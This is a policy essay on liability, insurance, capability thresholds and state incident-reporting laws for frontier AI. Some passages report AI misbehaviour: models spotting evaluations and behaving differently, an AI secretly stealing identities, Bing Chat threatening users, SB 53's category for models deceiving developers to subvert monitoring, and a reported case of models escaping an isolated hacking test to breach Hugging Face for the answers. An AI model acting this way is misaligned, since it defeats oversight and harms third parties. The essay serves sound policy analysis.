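Each trigger works in cases where the other fails, which suggests using both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) examines this idea. In the model, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential for harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across companies and has to set the same standard for all of them. Liability gives the more dangerous companies more reason to be careful, but they may lack the assets to pay or may never face a lawsuit.

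In his numerical example, an accident could cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on precautions. This is too much for companies that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that could cause more. The best standard changes if companies are also liable.

| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best required spending with liability | Companies whose spending the standard raises |
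|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

If liability works fairly well, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits will lead the more dangerous companies to spend more on safety than the standard requires. The standard then mainly affects the safer companies, which don't need to spend as much. If liability is weak enough, the threat of lawsuits won't lead any company to do more than the standard requires.

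The AI developer can pay in full for a $5 billion accident, but its assets cover only a tenth of the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe, which puts it in a far worse position than any company in the example. The same developer may therefore need a regulator to deter it from risking the catastrophe and only the threat of lawsuits to deter it from risking the accident, even if one model could cause both.

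Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies do not. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if the harm would be $10,000 greater than companies expect, and falls to zero if it would be $10,000 less. So a government that learned from its intelligence services that attackers were trying to misuse AI models would have a reason to tighten its rules, at least if it could not share the information with developers.

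*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It assumes that companies can pay damages and victims always sue, but that nobody knows in advance how much care a court will require. An earlier version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives the mathematics. Extra care helps a company by making accidents less costly and by making a court less likely to find the company negligent.

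If the company can predict the court's standard closely, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it may be more careful than it should be. If the standard is very hard to predict, a little extra care hardly changes the verdict. A company that thinks it has an even chance of winning will then count only about half of the harm that its precautions prevent, and will take too few of them. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a predictable standard and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an unpredictable one. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering, because courts have decided hardly any cases about it.

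A regulator can correct the shortfall by setting a minimum level of care. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad and colleagues argue that this minimum should be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability will push companies above it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof with one mild extra assumption. The lower minimum works only if companies that meet it can still lose a lawsuit. A law that protected all compliant AI developers from liability would take away their reason to do more than the minimum, so the minimum would have to be higher.

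### Tort law as the centrepiece or the gap-filler

Two articles from 2024 disagree about how large a role tort law should play in governing frontier AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think its role is important but subsidiary. They think it can fill the gap until legislatures pass proper regulation and support that regulation afterwards, but they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies that liability should come first, with other policies covering its weaknesses.

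Both sides agree that tort law has advantages. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Because courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, the threat of damages gives developers another reason to follow those rules.

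Van der Merwe and colleagues first doubt that victims can prove what caused their harm. Someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think imposing it would be unfair, and a company can't pay more than it has. Some harms, such as election interference, don't fit easily into a claim for injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that liability may discourage companies from investigating or recording their models' dangers, since a victim could use those records to show negligence.

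Weil accepts that existing tort law does not adequately deter the largest harms. He would let courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He also argues that the need to estimate risk is no objection to liability, because regulators have to estimate it too. A jury makes its estimate later, after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has more information.

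That is a good argument about the accuracy of the estimate, but deterrence depends on what the developer expects before the release. If the developer in the running case believes that skipping the precaution adds 0.01 points of risk and not 0.1, it expects a liability of $10 million, even if a jury would later adopt the higher figure. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) claims that liability can work despite deep disagreement about the risks of AI, and liability does spare the legislature from settling that disagreement. But if ten developers honestly estimated the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate would be the most willing to release its model, and its estimate might well be the wrong one. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the value of the prize.

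Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it would give developers a reason to invent better safety methods. Regulators can require companies to use established practices, but no one yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. He doubts that negligence liability would help much, because courts tend to assess negligence narrowly. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not usually whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to treat AI the same way and ask only whether the developer used well-established safety techniques.

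Strict liability would also help victims who could not identify the developer's mistake. In one of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user may have done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under strict liability, someone would still have to pay. But the incentive to find better precautions has the same limit as under any other form of liability. A new technique that prevented $1 billion of expected harm from the $1 trillion catastrophe would save the developer only $100 million.

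Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability might discourage useful work. Suppose a model would bring society $1.5 billion of benefits and cause $1 billion of expected harm, and the developer would keep $400 million of the benefits but pay for all of the harm. Releasing the model would leave society $500 million better off, but the developer would expect to lose $600 million and so would not release it. Weil replies that the government should subsidise such benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on other people. Subsidies would give better incentives if officials could measure the benefits, but these may be as hard to estimate as the risks.

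Weil also names situations in which liability would not be enough. Developers might rationally expect that no small accidents will reveal the danger before a catastrophe, or the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do nothing to prevent large ones. A company may be unable to keep foreign governments from stealing its model, however much liability it faces. If one company publishes a model's weights and its rivals hurry as a result, no court would hold the first company liable for an accident that a rival then causes. He accepts that some of these problems may need direct regulation.

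Weil is right that liability can provide most of the deterrence when a developer can pay for the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case on catastrophes, unless the developer has to pay for the risk in advance, which is partly why Weil proposes compulsory insurance.

### Insurance, minimum assets and the Price-Anderson Act

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. For the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example, that share would be 70% if they bought $100,000 of cover. For a developer with $100 billion, it would be 90% if the developer bought cover for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

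Weil would therefore require insurance, with the amount rising as models become more capable of causing harm. A developer could deploy its model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself. He describes this as a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. The developer's conduct triggers the duty to insure, but the insurer pays only after harm occurs.

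Suppose the law required insurance for the whole $1 trillion and the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution. It would charge $1 billion more if the developer had not, so the developer would prefer to spend the $300 million. Insurance does not fully solve the other two problems, which are that liability may never be enforced and that payment may come years later. An insurer that thought it had an even chance of never paying if the harm occurred would add only $500 million. If it also expected to invest the premium for ten years before paying, it would add even less, perhaps too little to deter the developer from skipping the precaution.

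Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured company pays the same premium however careless it is, so it takes no care. The developer would then have even less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured and had its own $100 billion to lose. Insurers can generally check safety equipment more easily than behaviour. They might be able to confirm that a developer keeps its model on secure computers, but struggle to tell whether its safety tests are any good.

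An insurer also cannot credibly promise to pay more than it owns. An insurer with $50 billion that covers a $1 trillion risk is itself judgment-proof, and may charge too little for the part it could never pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap, and that they may find the catastrophic risks of AI too uncertain and too large to insure.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more hopeful and makes a specific proposal. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business with an interest in the subject, though it did not fund the research. He asks when insurers prevent more harm than insurance causes. Insurers have sometimes done this by auditing companies, enforcing safety codes or paying for safety research. In other cases they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies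 to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout thinks insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI because companies are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to competitors. An accident at one company could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. But he does not expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance on its own, so he recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, a few major developers would buy this cover from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement merely by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

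A mutual would give each developer a reason to check on the others, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. The mutual would also have more money to lose than any one member. If five developers could each be made to contribute up to $100 billion, it could pay $500 billion. A member that skipped the precaution would then add $500 million to the mutual's expected losses, and the mutual would have good reason to charge that member the same amount. But with an even chance of escaping suit, the figure would fall to $250 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Developers would also probably not agree to risk everything they owned on a competitor's safety tests.

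A simpler way to make liability deter is to let only rich companies build dangerous models. Shavell objects to such minimum-asset rules. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm, but its expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who were willing to pay for the risk and might have run the plant carefully. For frontier AI, the minimum would have to be at least $300 billion to deter the developer even if liability were prompt and certain. That would exclude a careful company with $50 billion, admit a careless one with $300 billion, and leave very few companies in the market.

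Legislatures could also extend liability to a richer company that controls the developer, such as its parent, or let courts imprison executives. Shavell mentions both options. Prison can deter people whose companies cannot pay damages, but it is expensive for society, and executives who think a catastrophe is unlikely or far off may discount the threat of prison much as they would damages.

The Price-Anderson Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1957 for civilian nuclear power, is the best-known attempt to combine liability and insurance for catastrophes. According to Weil, the Act limits what nuclear companies owe after an accident and requires them to buy insurance up to that limit, while the public bears the risk of any damage beyond it. Weil criticises van der Merwe and colleagues for suggesting the Act as a model for AI, but their article mentions it only as an example of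 how a legislature can change ordinary liability rules.

His criticism of the Act itself is persuasive on deterrence. Suppose a similar law capped an AI developer's liability at $10 billion and required it to insure that amount. For a developer with $100 billion, the cost of adding 0.1 percentage points of risk would fall from $100 million to $10 million. For a small developer with $1 billion, it would rise from $1 million to $10 million, if the insurer could see the danger and charge for it. Both amounts are well below the $300 million cost of the precaution, so neither developer would take it.

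The Act gives victims a fund to claim against, but Congress also relied on strict safety regulations to keep reactors safe. Weil thinks those regulations almost entirely stopped the growth of nuclear power, but he also thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI system. He concludes that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves, directly or through private insurance. But a developer with $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion loss, whether or not the law caps its liability. If no insurer will cover the rest, the public bears it anyway, and only a rule that applies before the catastrophe can make the developer take the precaution.

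## What can be known before harm and what is learned from it

The most serious objection to act-centred triggers for AI is that nobody can yet reliably identify, before a catastrophe, the conduct that might cause one. An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights whether it will help someone make a virus as easily as he can check whether a hotel has sprinklers. Legislators therefore tie duties to things they can observe, such as the computing power used in training, the model's test results or the developer's revenue. These proxies for danger cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones, and if the errors are large enough, the law burdens harmless companies without protecting the public.

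In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars for advice on governing AI. Their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which advises legislators to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue, while a rule against misuse should be based on what a model can do. Legislators should also ask how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how easy the threshold quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which badly weakened compliance.

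### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Legislators favour it for setting thresholds because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. A developer can use established methods to estimate it before the run begins, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

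Training compute is a poor guide to danger, however. It does not reflect how many people will use a model or for what, and models that produce images need very different amounts of it from models that produce text. It also excludes the computing power used when a model runs, which developers increasingly add to improve its answers. When developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, it is unclear how much of the large model's training to count.

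Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Bommasani and colleagues put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If that pace holds, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leaders' will cross the same threshold about 20 months after them, when its model will be ordinary. Training methods also improve. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. In 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was evidence that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling.

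Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if legislators use compute at all, it works best as an easily applied first filter to find developers who may need a closer look. The EU's regulator can already consider other criteria, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the compute threshold.

How much a threshold's errors matter depends on the duty it triggers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute and cost thresholds for light duties such as registering a model with the government. If such a threshold catches the wrong company, that company only has to complete an unnecessary registration. They accept that a ban on some kinds of deployment would need a careful analysis of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials could change.

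### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software, so it measures something much closer to the danger itself. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that OpenAI thought in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out the need for them, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

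A test can overstate the danger. Making a virus is harder than answering questions about viruses because it also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). A test may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

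Understating the danger is the more worrying error. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. By February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models could tell an evaluation from real use and changed their behaviour accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some faults may appear only in real use, and that there are few systematic tests of how reliably AI agents work and no common standard for them.

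A failed test is therefore better evidence than a passed one. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and safe models always pass. If the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If the tests catch only 40 percent because dangerous models often recognise them, a pass lowers that chance only to about 3 percent. In both cases, a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Real tests also fail some safe models, but a regulator would still be right to trust a pass less as models get better at recognising tests.

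Test results also come too late to trigger some duties. A developer can test a model at intervals during training but has nothing to test before the run starts, so a duty to secure the computers beforehand cannot depend on the model's measured capability.

### Company size, spending and users

Headcount and revenue indicate whether a company can afford to comply, but they have little to do with how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual company-size thresholds for this reason. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a highly influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI could also count as small by headcount in 2025. A size threshold might also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Training cost, which SB 1047 used alongside compute, is more closely tied to the model, but it changes with the price of chips and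 is hard to compare between companies.

Size still makes sense as a second condition. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding annual revenue of $100 million to that bill's compute threshold, to avoid overburdening small start-ups. If the Attorney General found that small developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the office to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, but did not let it extend the law to them on its own authority.

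A law can also base obligations on the number of users, as the EU does for very large online platforms. This suits harms that grow with a product's popularity. But it would miss a model that only its developer's staff have used, and a single user may be enough to cause a massacre.

| Stand-in | When the developer knows the figure | Safe models it can catch | Dangerous models it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
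| **Training compute** | Before training | Large models with ordinary abilities | Efficient or specialised models |
| **Capability tests** | During or after training | Models that do well in exams but give attackers little practical help | Models that recognise the test or fail only in real use |
| **Headcount or revenue** | Before training | A large bank's experiments | Models from small laboratories |
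| **Number of users** | After release | Popular models with harmless uses | Models with one malicious user |

### Regulating uses instead of development

Errors of this kind were central to Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law about the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model. He also feared the bill could harm innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

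If small models are dangerous, that is a reason to cover them too, since exempting large models would not make small ones safer. Newsom himself wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. He objected to the bill because it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

His point about settings is central to the case for regulating uses. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the same ability lets a model write phishing emails and ordinary marketing, and that a model that can discuss virology in detail might speed up work on a weapon or a vaccine. The developer can't tell which it will be. A hospital that uses a model to advise on treatment knows what the model is for and can check the advice, so rules for hospitals can be more precise than rules for developers.

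A regulator could enforce such rules before any harm occurred, for example by fining the hospital for using an unchecked model. The trigger would still be act-centred, but the duty would fall on the user instead of the developer. Regulating uses works well if the user can be identified and wants to obey the law. It does little about a terrorist, a thief with a copy of the weights, or a model that escapes control while the developer is still testing it. In those cases the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to act. Curl and Rozenshtein also think prevention is worth more when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond, which is true of most of the catastrophes that worry legislators.

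*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a broader case against restricting development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and think preventive rules suit it poorly because its risks are hard to establish before deployment. Car insurers can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of similar crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

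Kapoor and Narayanan would rely mainly on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Examples include finding and repairing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In their 2026 essay, they add that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm nobody has yet seen, or if it burdens the maker of a tool rather than the person who misuses it. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

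Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the probabilities lack a solid foundation, but this does not make release the safe choice, because an estimate of zero is no easier to justify than one of 10 percent. Their argument then depends on the principle that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify doing so, which is weaker for a company's commercial product than for a person's private life. Resilience also has limits. It cannot reverse deaths, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new model at once, without the slow changes a business has to make, and that the US government's record on resilience is poor.

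The political objections concern regulatory capture. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. Rules that only a few rich companies can satisfy would concentrate the AI industry further. A company that wants to keep its rivals out also has more to gain from capturing an agency that decides which models may be released than from capturing one that only collects test results.

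Restrictions can also prevent innovation, and that loss is hard to measure. Nobody can identify the patients an unreleased model would have helped cure, so a mistaken restriction can go unnoticed for as long as a mistaken release.

### What a clean record proves

A legislature that waits for harm does not have to guess which models are dangerous. But rare harms provide evidence very slowly.

Suppose developers have released 30 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release had carried a 9.5 percent risk, the chance of getting through all 30 safely would have been 0.905^30, or about 5 percent. Statisticians conventionally rule out a hypothesis only when the observed result would have been less than 5 percent likely under it, so the record is still consistent with a risk of nearly 10 percent per release.

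Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit on the risk per trial, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. This is because, if each trial has risk *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) and falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 safe releases. In the running example, a $300 million precaution is worth taking if it removes more than 0.03 percentage points of risk. Developers would need 10,000 releases without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the risk of a release without the precaution was below that level.

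Thirty safe releases provide little evidence for distinguishing a small risk from one ten times larger. The chance that all thirty would be safe is 97 percent if the risk per release is 0.1 percent, and 74 percent if it is 1 percent. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should then be only about 57 percent confident in the lower one.

The calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky. If newer models are more dangerous, a good record with older ones is even weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successful flights were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine safe flights alone can't rule out a 28 percent risk per flight, so the warnings deserved more weight than the record.

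A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring each year takes 1,000 years on average to happen. There is a 99 percent chance that it will not happen in the first ten years, and legislators who wanted proof of the danger would probably be reassured by those years. Even a catastrophe would leave the level of risk unclear. If one of 30 releases had gone wrong, the risk per release could be anything from about 0.1 percent to 17 percent. Investigators might learn a great deal about how that disaster happened, but much less about how soon to expect another.

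Outcomes are far more informative about frequent harms than about rare ones. If a chatbot holds 30,000 conversations without giving a certain kind of dangerous advice, the rule of three puts the rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A popular chatbot can have that many conversations in a day.

### Tracing harm and judging it afterwards

People can learn little from a harm if they cannot find out what caused it. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI systems are so opaque, and pass through so many companies, that victims often cannot trace their injury to anyone's mistake. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that an American developer published, and the chatbot gives wrong information. The local company may well be liable, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

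Delay makes this worse, because if patients fall ill five years later, the company may have changed the model several times and deleted the conversations. Tran doubts that prediction works much better, since some harms emerge only once people use a system, and would put more effort into compensation.

Even when the cause is clear, people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants learned that the city had skipped the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent.

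The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it skipped the $300 million precaution because good evidence put the added risk at 0.01 percentage points, which made skipping it reasonable under Hand's formula. If 100,000 people then died, a jury might struggle to believe that the estimate had been sensible. Weil counts knowing how the system failed as a jury's advantage over a regulator, but that knowledge also makes it harder to judge fairly what the developer should have known.

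Hindsight bias may make companies too cautious about harms they can pay for, but it adds little deterrence against catastrophes that would bankrupt them. Strict liability largely avoids this bias. An inspector who judges a release in advance also avoids it, but may make the opposite mistake and accept careless conduct as normal after 30 safe releases.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". As Bommasani and colleagues quote it, rules based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if legislators wait for stronger evidence and capabilities advance suddenly in the meantime, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

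Many opponents of SB 1047 preferred to wait. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and others, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also quote Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other technology, such as a search engine. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, as Bommasani and colleagues also recommend, but asking for it to be measured first does not settle who will measure it.

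Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report from which other researchers could learn what had gone wrong. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also neglect harms that are harder to study. And industries have exploited calls for more research, as when tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

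Their main argument rests on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process rules govern how they go about it, as a nutrition label does. Ignorance about AI's risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce the missing information.

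This argument is persuasive, although the line between process rules and substantive rules is less sharp than the food example suggests. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but if the tests take three months, it also bans the release for three months. The argument also leaves open how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise for its vague demands for evidence. He was then a lead writer of the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. They found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even between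 their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. None of the new evidence required a catastrophe, and much of it came from developers' own tests.

### Duties that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for laws of this kind, and most concern documentation. The table groups the most relevant ones.

| Duty | What people learn from it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Register large models** | Which companies are building them | A form |
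| **Test models and record the results** | What each model can do, and later how well the tests predicted its faults | Staff, computing time and perhaps some delay |
| **Let outsiders test them** | Whether the developer's results hold up | Fees, and the risk of giving outsiders access |
| **Publish results and safety plans** | How companies' precautions compare | Work to remove secrets |
| **Monitor models after release** | Faults that appear only in real use | Continuing staff time, and some loss of users' privacy |

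Several of these duties should require little extra work from frontier developers, because the largest ones have already promised to assess risks and release models in stages. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the information these duties require for their own use. Many researchers support transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions on development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that governments could greatly help research by getting frontier developers to report more.

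Liability gives companies a reason not to record dangers, which duties to test and keep records also help counter. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and Casper and colleagues cite a case that Ford lost partly because of its internal communications about risk. Record-keeping duties would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which would make it riskier to treat the paperwork as a formality.

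American legislatures have to draft disclosure duties carefully, because forcing a company to publish something may violate its freedom of speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose uncontroversial facts. A developer's test scores probably fit that description better than its opinion about the chance of a catastrophe.

Another worry is that reports will lead to heavier regulation. They might, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that more regulation was needed. Companies can fairly ask for protection against officials who misread the results, but they have a much weaker claim to withholding the results from the public.

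The running example shows how much a testing duty could save. Suppose a compute threshold covers 20 models. The $300 million precaution would prevent $1 billion of expected harm for one of them and none for the other 19, but nobody knows which model is the dangerous one. Requiring the precaution for all 20 would cost $6 billion. Requiring $5 million of tests for each would cost $100 million, and if the tests identified the dangerous model, taking the precaution for that model alone would bring the total to $400 million.

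The tests are worth their cost even if they have only slightly more than a one in seven chance of finding the dangerous model, provided they never fail a safe one. False alarms matter more, because each adds a needless $300 million, and two would cancel the whole gain even if the tests were sure to find the dangerous model.

This assumes that a developer takes the precaution when its model fails the test. If it can publish the bad result and release the model anyway, the public has paid $100 million for only a warning. A legislature that requires tests must therefore also decide what a developer has to do after a failed one, though that rule would burden only the company whose model failed rather than all 20.

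## Near misses and small harms as triggers

Accidents, like tests, can show that a model is dangerous before it causes a catastrophe. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, such as when a thief copies a model's weights and never uses them. In other cases, a fault injures a few people when it could have injured thousands. A duty that begins with either kind of event has an intermediate trigger. Legislators who use such a trigger do not have to guess which conduct is dangerous, because something has already gone wrong, or wait for a disaster.

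A near miss or small harm can trigger a duty to report it or to pay for it. American state laws on frontier AI use such events to trigger reporting duties.

### California's four kinds of incident

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

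| Kind of incident | What must happen | Reportable without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **Theft or tampering** | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury | No |
| **Catastrophe** | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| **Loss of control** | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | No |
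| **Deception** | A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

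The first three kinds leave large gaps. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million, the developer would not have to report that either, because the loss would be too small to count as a catastrophe and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. SB 1047 would have made developers report a theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

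SB 53 also covered more incidents at first. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments that addressed opponents' concerns limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The act's whistleblower provisions still use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the act protects and does not change what a company must report.

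New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Both states set shorter reporting deadlines than California, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| State | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
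|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours |
| **New York** | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 24 hours |
| **Illinois** | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 24 hours |

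Anthropic had wanted California's 15-day reporting period in SB 1047 instead of 72 hours. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by investigating slowly, because the reporting period can start before the company has reached a conclusion.

The 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority. In California it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its ability to prevent harm. A theft of weights that put people in imminent danger but had not yet injured anyone would not count, so the rule would not require a warning.

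### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested the deception clause. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off, in an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The models found a way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

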